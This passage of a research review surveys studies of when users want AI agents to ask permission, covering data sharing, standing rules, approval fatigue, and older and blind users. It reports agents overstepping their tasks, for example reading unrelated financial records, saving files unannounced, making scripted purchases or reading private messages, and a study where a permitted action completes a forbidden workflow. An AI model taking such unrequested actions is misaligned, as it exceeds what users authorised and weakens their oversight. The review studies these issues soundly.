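The Wizard-of-Oz study lists participants' reasons but doesn't report how many gave each one, so it doesn't show which reasons matter most. The payment task was in the rental scenario and the contact with customer service was in the shopping scenario, so participants could not compare the two from experience. The participants were also technology workers taking part in their employer's research. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) appears to summarise the same sessions, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

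### Private data and steps outside the task

Privacy explains little of the difference between the student tasks. Students most wanted to be asked about the email and least wanted to be asked about the submission check, though both tasks had the same privacy label. The comparison is a weak test, because the documents were invented and the students had no secrets to protect. Before the sessions, 14 of the 20 students had named the privacy of their files or accounts as a concern about using OpenClaw. Several were also uneasy that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline, a task the researchers had labelled low in privacy.

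Participants in the Wizard-of-Oz study often wanted to settle privacy questions before the agent started work. One compared this to installing a phone app, which asks for access to contacts or folders. Another never wanted an agent to open a health app. They wanted standing rules more than they wanted to be asked during the task. But they did want the agent to ask if it tried to go beyond the access it already had, for example by switching on the microphone during a browser task.

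An agent that reads unrelated financial records has also gone beyond its task. Software practitioners are reluctant to approve requests that don't fit the task, as the previous section described, and some students noticed similar steps. OpenClaw saved the two-day schedule as a file without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file, and one complained that the agent hadn't told them about it. Yet the average wish to be asked first was only 2.55 for that task. Many people may be satisfied if the agent tells them about a harmless extra step after taking it.

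### Choices people want to make themselves

People may also want to approve an action because they care about making the choice. One shopper in the Wizard-of-Oz study disliked the agent assuming which of two quite different products they wanted, but did not mind it guessing when the options led to similar outcomes. The students' internship comparison was also personal, but they had little wish to be asked, presumably because the agent made a recommendation and left the decision to them.

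Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that people's willingness to delegate a task to AI depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. They gathered about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks. For each task, about five people imagined doing it themselves and about five others imagined asking someone else to do it. Respondents chose among doing the task alone, leading with help from AI, letting AI lead with help from a person, and full automation. They seldom chose full automation, and it was not the average preference for any task.

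Across Lubars and Tan's survey, trust in the machine's ability had the strongest link with delegation, with a correlation of 0.52 for tasks that respondents would otherwise do themselves. Neither motivation nor risk had a statistically significant link after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. Two tasks illustrate the possible role of motivation. People were much keener to read their child a bedtime story than to schedule an important business meeting (4.8 against 2.6 out of 5), and they were less willing to delegate the story, although they considered the meeting riskier. Only about five people rated each task.

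Wheeler and colleagues found a similar pattern seven years later. Worry about a less fulfilling life was only weakly linked to wanting less automation, at 0.08 of a point for each extra point of worry, about a sixth of the figure for trust. Neither a task's effect on someone's identity or long-term well-being nor its effect on the well-being of people they cared about had a detectable link of its own. However, affecting other people's well-being is different from being visible to them.

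Both surveys asked how much of a whole task people would hand over, but individual steps matter now that agents can act. When a program only drafts an email, the user approves it by pressing "send", so nobody has to design a permission request. Once the program can also send the email, people are happy to delegate the drafting but may want to approve the sending. In the 2019 survey, respondents could choose an AI that led the task and asked them for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", without saying which steps that covered.

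## How much do expectations differ between people?

People often disagree about the same action. One traveller is happy for an agent to pay a hotel deposit, while another wants to approve every charge. Letting each user choose their own settings would deal with that difference, but one person's answers also vary with the situation. Someone may let an agent read a calendar but not a tax return, and a single personal setting cannot cover both. Expectations also change over time. A user who checks every step in the first week may have stopped by the third month, and their old settings will then make the agent ask more often than they want.

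A single survey percentage may not show whether expectations differ between people or between situations. If half the answers in a survey say that an agent should ask before it shares data, half the respondents may always want it to ask, or every respondent may want it to ask about half the data. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask each person about several situations. The student experiment in the previous section did this, and the same people wanted to be asked much more about one task than about the others. To see how people's expectations change over time, researchers would also have to question them again later, and there is much less evidence of that kind.

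### Sharing data in eight areas of life

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, compared decisions across both people and situations. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a future personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, such as booking a flight, they decided whether the assistant could share specific pieces of their data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service.

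They could choose "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". The first and last are standing rules. The last column of the table is the total for the two "ask me next time" answers.

| Area | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
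| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

Even in finance, outright refusal was uncommon. Most people who did not want a standing rule approved the current request but wanted the assistant to ask again next time. With the banking tool, for example, 50.6% of answers were "yes, but ask me next time" and 11.3% were "no, but ask me next time".

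Answers varied a lot within these broad areas. In travel, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving the calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant fetched documents such as passport scans and visa records. In entertainment, the figure was 68.3% for a music service and 34.4% for web browsing.

Participants who had named travel as a privacy concern chose "always share" only 20.3% of the time there, compared with 36.0% for the whole sample. But they also chose "never share" less often (3.8% against 10.5%). Their concern seems to have made them want more say over each request rather than have the agent block access. In finance, by contrast, people who had named the area as a concern chose "always share" about as often as everyone else.

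The study covers only data sharing, so it does not show how far people differ over payments, deletions or sent messages.

### How consistent each person is

Wu and colleagues also checked whether each participant gave the same answer to every request in an area. They seem to have counted both kinds of "yes" as allowing a request and both kinds of "no" as denying it. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or denied everything in each of two areas, entertainment and the smart home. That share was between 49.2% and 56.4% for work, health and social life, and between 32.1% and 44.4% for shopping, finance and travel.

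Answers about entertainment were consistent partly because participants said yes so often, to 98.5% of requests involving the music service and 92.0% of those involving a film database. The number of tools explains less. The smart-home and shopping questions each involved only one tool (a lighting control and Amazon, respectively), but answers about shopping were much more mixed.

An agent that shared entertainment data by default would therefore match most people's yes-or-no answers, and one question could identify many of the rest. In finance, shopping and travel, more than half of participants gave mixed answers, so neither a single default nor a personal setting for the whole area would suit them.

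Mixed answers can come from a rule that depends on the type of data, rather than from indecision. Wu and colleagues examined the ten participants whose answers varied most within an area. All ten rated privacy as very important, and seven used AI frequently. In finance, people in this group often refused to share social security numbers, bank account numbers and passwords, but allowed the assistant to share their tax filing status or savings goals.

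People who answer consistently may still want the agent to ask every time. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" to every entertainment request counts as perfectly consistent, and 41.5% of answers in that area asked the assistant to check again. An agent can predict that such a person will say yes, but that doesn't show they are willing to be left out of the decision.

People were also fairly consistent across areas. For 46.3% of participants, the share of requests they allowed varied little from one area to another (a standard deviation below 0.1), and for 8.9% it didn't vary at all. But one participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home and tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life. An agent that learned this person's habits from travel bookings would share shopping data that they would tend to withhold.

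### Where people disagree with each other

Wu and colleagues report the standard deviation of people's answers for each type of data. If each answer counts as a yes or a no, the highest possible value is 0.5, which means an even split. Account credentials and employment details both came to 0.498, a split of roughly 55% to 45%. Payment details came to 0.482, or about 63% to 37%. At the other end, music listening history came to 0.125, so about 98% of people gave the same answer. People also largely agreed about medical test results (0.244), although health data is often considered sensitive.

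A universal default works worst for passwords, identity documents and payment details, where a mistake could harm the user most. Whichever default the designer picks for account credentials, nearly half of users would have picked the other. The obvious solution is for the agent to ask about these types of data, and most tasks involve so little of them that asking need not mean constant interruptions.

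Wu and colleagues emphasise how similar people's preferences are. Among pairs of participants who saw the same requests, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. The researchers used this similarity to help train a model that predicts people's answers. But much of the similarity reflects a general willingness to share. For every tool in the study, participants said yes to more than 70% of requests, and two people who each said yes to a random 80% of requests would agree on 68% of them by chance.

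### Age, familiarity with AI and concern about privacy

Younger people were more willing to give standing permission. Participants under 25 chose "always share" for 35.0% of requests, compared with 25.5% for those over 55. This 9.5-point gap is less than a third of the gap between entertainment and finance (33.4 points), so an agent would learn more from what the data is for than from the user's age. With about 200 participants in four age groups, the true age gap could be noticeably larger or smaller.

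Wu and colleagues found that people with more education granted fewer permissions overall, and they found no substantial difference between men and women. Participants who were more familiar with AI tools chose "always share" more often and "never share" less often. Participants who used AI more often or trusted it more showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.

By contrast, Wheeler and colleagues found no detectable effect of general familiarity with language models or of how often people used them, although people who had used AI for the same task wanted more automation. The two results can both be true because Wheeler and colleagues held trust in the agent and several other factors constant, while Wu and colleagues just compared groups. Any effect of familiarity that works by raising trust would therefore disappear from Wheeler and colleagues' estimate. But if only experience with the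 particular task matters, someone who uses a chatbot every day may be as cautious as a beginner the first time an agent books a flight for them.

Concern about privacy predicted people's choices less consistently. The participants who described themselves as most concerned chose "never share" more often than others, but people with a medium level of concern chose "always share" less often than the most concerned did. A setup screen that asked "How much do you care about privacy?" and chose the settings accordingly would therefore choose the wrong ones for many people. Wu and colleagues caution that people may not judge their own attitudes accurately. They also asked about privacy at the start of the study to make participants more careful, so people may share more readily in daily life.

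### When people share more than the task needs

Over-permissioning means sharing data that a task doesn't need, such as a passport number for a domestic flight that doesn't require one. Under-permissioning means withholding data that the task does need. To study both, Wu and colleagues added unnecessary data to five of the 20 requests and warned participants throughout that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

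Only 3.0% of participants never shared data the task didn't need, while 8.9% never withheld data it did need. Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and 18.7% did so for at least nine in ten types of data. Participants shared the name of a work chat group in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, perhaps because they weren't sure what it was for. They were more cautious with obviously personal data, withholding a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0%, even though the task often depended on it.

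Some of this caution was a response to the assistant's mistakes. The share of participants who used "never share" at least once was 68.0% when all the requested data was necessary and 78.8% when the assistant also asked for unnecessary data.

Participants had also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need, so Wu and colleagues could compare what people shared with what they believed was needed.

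| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% |

When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary for a task, they shared it 78.2% of the time. It is hard to call this a preference for sharing the data, because they wanted the task done and thought they had to share it. A traveller who learned that the airline didn't need their passport number might well withdraw permission.

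When participants knew that the data was unnecessary, they shared it 37.6% of the time, so a misunderstanding about the task cannot explain those choices. They may not have minded sharing it, or they may have thought it would improve the result or clicked without much thought.

The two figures differ by about 40 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of how much sharing depended on the mistaken belief. The estimate is probably too high because the two rows contain different kinds of data. People can easily see that a music service doesn't need their social security number, and they would be reluctant to share it anyway. It is harder to tell whether a work tool needs the name of a chat group, but few people would mind sharing it.

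Wu and colleagues interpret the 78.2% as a sign that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong. That fits the result, but participants had to guess what unfamiliar tools required, so they could also have reached the wrong belief by themselves. The researchers decided what each invented tool needed, and a reasonable person might sometimes disagree.

When participants wrongly thought the task needed the data, they chose "always share" in about 30% of cases, which would turn one misunderstanding into a permanent rule. In about 48%, they agreed to share but wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which leaves a chance to correct the mistake. If permission requests explained why the task needed the data, or marked the data as optional, people's answers would reflect their preferences more accurately. Otherwise, an agent that learns from past approvals will learn people's mistakes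 along with their preferences.

### How experience changes what people check

The largest source of evidence on experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings, and users could interrupt it while it worked.

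Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

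Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in when users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But interrupting can't replace every permission request. A developer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file and restore the old version, but stopping an agent after it has sent an email doesn't unsend the email.

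Other explanations are possible. Some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. It adds that people may hand over control more slowly in other fields, because software is unusually easy to test and review.

The least and most experienced users in the comparison may also be different kinds of people. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. If cautious users tend to give up early or use the agent less, the rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. To show that individuals become more permissive, a study would need to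 follow the same accounts from their first session.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they had more practice, because the agent made fewer mistakes, or both.

The default setting has also changed since then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans now start with auto mode, a form of automated review. A new user who never changes the settings would have looked cautious in the first study but would look trusting today. Settings are therefore weak evidence of what a person wants unless the person chose them.

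The same person may also supervise an agent differently from one day to the next. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents more or less closely depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. A developer who approves everything may therefore be tired or short of time rather than more trusting of the agent.

### Older and disabled users

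There are few studies of how older people want agents to behave, and most are small. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, interviewed 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. They recruited most participants from senior centres in low-income areas. Each interview included short illustrated stories in which an agent did something intrusive, such as reporting a person's overspending to their spouse or locking the front door to stop someone with memory problems from wandering off.

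Many of the healthy participants wanted to stay in charge. A 74-year-old woman didn't want help with her finances because she checked her bank account almost every day. An 84-year-old woman said she would talk to a friend who owed her money before letting the agent ask for it. One man thought an agent should stay out of family finances altogether, but another thought the agent in the story was right to report the overspending.

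Participants with memory problems were more willing to let an agent step in. A 69-year-old man said that if he started making frequent mistakes with money, "my children need to know". Several healthy participants rejected an agent for now but expected to want one that already knew them well if their memory failed. Chang and colleagues conclude that an agent's role should change as a person's abilities do. However, they compared people at different stages and did not follow the same people over time.

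Permission requests aren't enough on their own for users with memory loss, because they rely on the user's judgement. Some healthy participants were sure they would notice their own decline, but one of them described a 92-year-old mother-in-law who had knocked off about four side mirrors and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car. For someone in that position, the agent may need to consult a second person, whom the user would have to choose while still able to.

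Older adults often prefer agents that wait for a request and that they can switch off, according to studies reviewed in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025). Some liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on being able to disable them. Much of that research concerned voice assistants and similar systems, which can do less than current agents. According to An, how well agents' autonomy matches older people's wishes is understudied.

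Research with disabled users is just as limited. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) reports on a three-week diary study in which blind people who rely on screen readers used an agent in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. They wanted it to confirm before it changed settings, modified files or deleted anything, and also when the result would be hard for them to check. Studies of sighted users tend to miss this last reason. A sighted person may notice at a glance that an agent has opened the wrong menu, while a screen reader presents the same window piece by piece. An agent might therefore need to ask one user for permission but not another before taking the same action, even if both care equally about the outcome.

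The diary study included no sighted people, so it can't show whether blind users want agents to ask more often than sighted users do. It also left out people with low vision who use magnifiers or high-contrast displays. *Morae* (2025), which describes an agent that pauses for the user's choices, began with a one-week field study of only four blind people.

### Few comparisons between countries

There is hardly any evidence on whether expectations differ between cultures. Wu and colleagues and Wheeler and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States. So did *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), mainly for budget reasons, although its research team was preparing a comparison between countries.

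Some of the surveys described earlier included several countries, but we can learn little from them about how expectations differ between countries. The summaries of the deliberative forum don't separate the American participants from the Indian ones. The Collective Intelligence Project's sample averages only about 14 people per country, far too few to compare countries.

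## Do people enforce the limits they say they want?

Someone who says in a survey that an agent should never read their private messages may still tap "allow" when the agent asks. Yan measured how often this happens, in the experiment that compared asking before each action, automated review and standing rules. In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents online, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry, and kept the results of 113 people.

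### Eight questions and a simulated day

Participants first imagined having an assistant with access to their email, calendar, transport, bank and other services. They then answered eight questions about what it should do, two for each of the four kinds of action that the standing rules cover. The possible answers were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never".

| Kind of action | First question | Second question |
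|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Paying a necessary fee of under $40 to finish something the user requested | Buying an optional add-on or pass the user didn't request |
| Sending or publishing | Sending a message to someone the user named | Posting a public update about the user, unrequested |
| Deleting | Deleting obvious junk or a duplicate when the user has asked it to tidy up | Permanently deleting an old record the user didn't ask it to touch |
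| Private information | Looking through the user's financial accounts, unrequested, to help with a budget | Reading the user's private messages, unrequested, to fill in some details |

Yan reports only how the answers paired up for the 35 people who later set standing rules, not how many people gave each answer to each question. Each person gave four pairs of answers, for a total of 140 pairs. In 52 of these, the person chose "Ask me first" both times. In 22, they chose "Do it automatically" twice or "Never" twice. In the other 66, the two answers differed, which isn't surprising, because three of the four pairs of questions contrast something the user requested with something the user didn't.

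Everyone then supervised the agent through the same scripted day. It dealt with the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were required, such as booking a $35 ride and replying to a dinner invitation. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Nothing on the screen showed participants which actions were required and which were overreach.

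One group of 34 people had to allow or deny all 18 actions. Another 44 had automated review, in which a model had judged each action in advance. It let eight run and sent ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The remaining 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fitted none of these kinds and ran automatically.

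### Standing rules stopped the least

| | Request before each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had written their own rules let through about 1.4 more overreach actions each than people who answered every request. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates a gap of 20.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 32. The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it is not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in every group, so the differences don't come from one group refusing everything. Participants reported high control under all three designs,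 including the one that stopped the least.

Late recruitment is a weakness here, though it probably didn't create the result. Yan assigned the first wave of participants at random, but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. These later recruits make up 19 of the group's 35 members and could have been more permissive to begin with. In the first wave alone, the gap between standing rules and a request for every action was even larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of those people had standing rules.

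The rules stopped so little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four of their rules. As a result, participants received permission requests for 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", while "never" blocked 31. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran.

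Choosing "ask" was reasonable, given how broad the categories were. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions in all. But breadth only partly explains the choice. Both of the day's actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that both would be overreach, though, and an assistant can have a good reason to open a message.

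People also became less decisive when an answer would become a rule. In 22 pairs, someone had said "Do it automatically" twice or "Never" twice. Only 11 of those pairs led to the matching rule, and Yan's totals imply that 10 of the other 11 became "ask".

### Which unrequested actions people approved

All three groups received requests for the same seven overreach actions, in the same words. The table shows how often each group approved them. People with standing rules received a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so the last column also gives the counts.

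| Overreach action | Request before each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% (31 of 31) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% (17 of 23) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% (15 of 23) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% (17 of 29) |
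| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% (15 of 31) |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and the public post had the lowest approval rate in every group. The post's low rate fits the students' reaction to the sent email, since other people can see both, though a post announcing that someone is away from home may also seem unsafe. In the first column, the other five actions had nearly equal approval rates, even though they involve quite different losses (money, a deleted file, privacy). With 34 people in that group, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

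### Inattention, a change of mind or a welcome action

An approved overreach action isn't necessarily a failure. The airport call, for example, costs the user nothing and might save a wasted journey. By Yan's measure, a design that blocked the call would score better on protection, even though nearly nine in ten people accepted it. Without the call, approval falls to 32% for people who answered every request and 61% for people with standing rules, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on it.

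Participants who decided on all 18 actions allowed 94.1% of the required ones but only 40.3% of the overreach, so they weren't approving everything by reflex. They averaged about eight seconds on each request, and people with standing rules averaged about nine. But people can read a request properly and still not notice that it goes beyond the task. The eight earlier questions stated when the user hadn't requested something, while participants had to work that out themselves for the requests during the day.

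Some people approved things they had ruled out a few minutes earlier. All seven overreach actions except the airport call resembled one of the eight questions. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests (43%) that concerned something they had answered "Never" to. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one such request. These approvals broke no rule, because the same people had chosen "ask" after answering "Never".

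Earlier answers still had some bearing on later decisions. Yan's counts imply that participants approved 78 of 112 requests, or 70%, when their earlier answer had been "Ask me first" or "Do it automatically". The 43% also leaves out people who meant "Never" firmly enough to set a "never" rule, because the software then blocked the action and no request appeared. People therefore went back on less than 43% of all "Never" answers.

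A change of mind can be sensible. The question about an optional add-on gave no price, and someone who objects to the idea may not object to $12 of insurance. "Never" also meant that the agent would block the action without asking, and someone who disliked the action might still not want to rule it out. Yan's final screen listed the actions that had run and asked participants whether each was fine or not what they wanted. The answers could have helped to separate regret from acceptance, but the paper doesn't report them.

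None of this explains why people with standing rules approved more of the same actions. Fatigue should make people who face more requests approve more overreach, but those who faced the most approved the least. The comparison isn't randomised, because people's own rules determined which requests they saw, and those who chose "never" for private information dropped out of the count for bank records and messages. That explains only a small part of the gap, though. Counting everything blocked by "never" as a refusal and everything that ran under "allow" as an approval lowers the group's approval rate from 66.8% to 60.4%, still 20 points above the 40.3% for people who answered every request. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel they have already been careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

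The day also had no real consequences, so nobody lost $25 or had their messages read. People might well refuse more when the money and messages are their own, but they might refuse less if they are actually rushing to an airport.

### Approval in daily use

Developers who use coding agents make these decisions with real files at stake, and they approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after repeated requests and approve them without judging.

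A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, however, because most requests from a coding agent are for routine steps the task needs. Suppose one request in 50 is overreach, and people respond as they did in Yan's first group, allowing 94.1% of required actions and 40.3% of overreach. They would approve 93% of requests overall while refusing most of the overreach. To tell whether users are paying attention, researchers need to know how users respond to overreach specifically.

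In a test commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

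Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. But fatigue can't explain why more than eight in ten testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment, where losing a file wouldn't have harmed them. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default.

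The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of refusal. Still, users who reject that many plans do care what the agent does. They may care more about the approach than about each command, or they may find a plan in plain language easier to judge.

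Developers' accounts of their own behavior are consistent with this. Of the 107 software practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one description. About a quarter (25.2%) focused on the command or title, and 31.8% checked which file the request named. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate.

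In the interviews, one practitioner said it was exhausting to read and approve each request. Another said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

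Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they check an agent's code and respond to its requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but people who use agents more may hear about more incidents and receive more requests.

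Many developers eventually stop permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Some of these rules allow practically any command. By contrast, Yan's participants chose "ask" for four rules in five. But they faced a single day of 18 actions, and the requests took about two minutes of their time, while a developer may face hundreds of requests. Still, 22.4% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents refuse to grant blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

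Skipping permission requests sometimes leads to mishandled files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the permission request didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes problems, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

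### Requests that leave out what matters

The 31 reports of unclear requests suggest another reason people approve things they would object to. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but whoever approves it allows whatever code is in that file to run. The user could read the request carefully and still not know what they were agreeing to.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. In its main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

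Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had stated. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of request.

| What the request showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
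| The user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 55.0% of the violations when they saw the short description, and 32.5% when they saw the restriction and the full log. Hossain and colleagues developed the version with the restriction themselves, and its advantage over the plain log is uncertain because a study of this size could produce such a difference by chance. The larger drop from the short description suggests that many people approve violations because the request doesn't include enough information.

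But the longer versions may also have made people more attentive. They took at least twice as long to judge, and volunteers found them noticeably more demanding. Someone who spends 16 seconds on a request during an experiment might spend two seconds on it at work, which is too little time to make much use of a log of a dozen earlier steps. Even with the most informative version, people approved almost a quarter of the violations.

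Yan's participants had to infer less, since a request such as "Read your private messages" describes the action plainly. Missing information is therefore less likely to explain why they approved requests, although they did have to remember what task the assistant had been given.

### Deleting it yourself or asking the agent

The jobs people keep for themselves are also evidence of their limits. Most of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were reluctant to let an agent delete files. If people act on that reluctance, they should hand over deletions less often than other jobs when they have a choice.

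*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) had 73 undergraduates complete 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Some tasks only required looking something up, while others required creating, changing or deleting a record. Twenty-five students could use either the ordinary pages or a built-in AI assistant, and another 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The rest had no assistant.

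Students with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting a record or looking something up, 0.35 for creating a record, and 0.25 for changing one. These differences were not statistically significant, and there is no sign in them that students preferred to do deletions themselves.

The differences between people were much larger. Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, and this share hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the instruction to rely on it. Some students who were told to rely on the assistant seldom or never used it. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines might explain this, but they didn't measure trust.

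Dizon and colleagues call the result on deletion inconclusive. Counting messages doesn't show whether a student handed over a deletion without checking or first asked the assistant to confirm which record it had found. The tasks also told students what to delete, and the records weren't their own, whereas the practitioners had been thinking about their own files and an agent that proposes the deletion itself. People may not mind handing over a deletion they have already decided on, even if they would hesitate over one the agent proposed.

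### The same gap on Android phones

Researchers found a similar gap between the limits people say they want and the ones they enforce long before AI agents existed. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones.

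In both studies, only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed. Just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. So most people who ignored the list can't have weighed its risks and accepted them.

The two studies also show how much people can overstate their caution when they describe their own behavior. A majority of survey respondents said they had at least once decided against an app because of its permissions. When Felt and colleagues asked laboratory participants for specifics, only 20% could describe such an occasion in any detail. The two groups were different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to be wary when 47.7% of practitioners say they read an agent's requests carefully.

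In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) asked people about access they had already granted to apps. They lent 36 people modified phones for a week and installed the apps each person normally used. The phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading the user's location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants reviewed the screenshots and said whether they would have prevented the access if they could.

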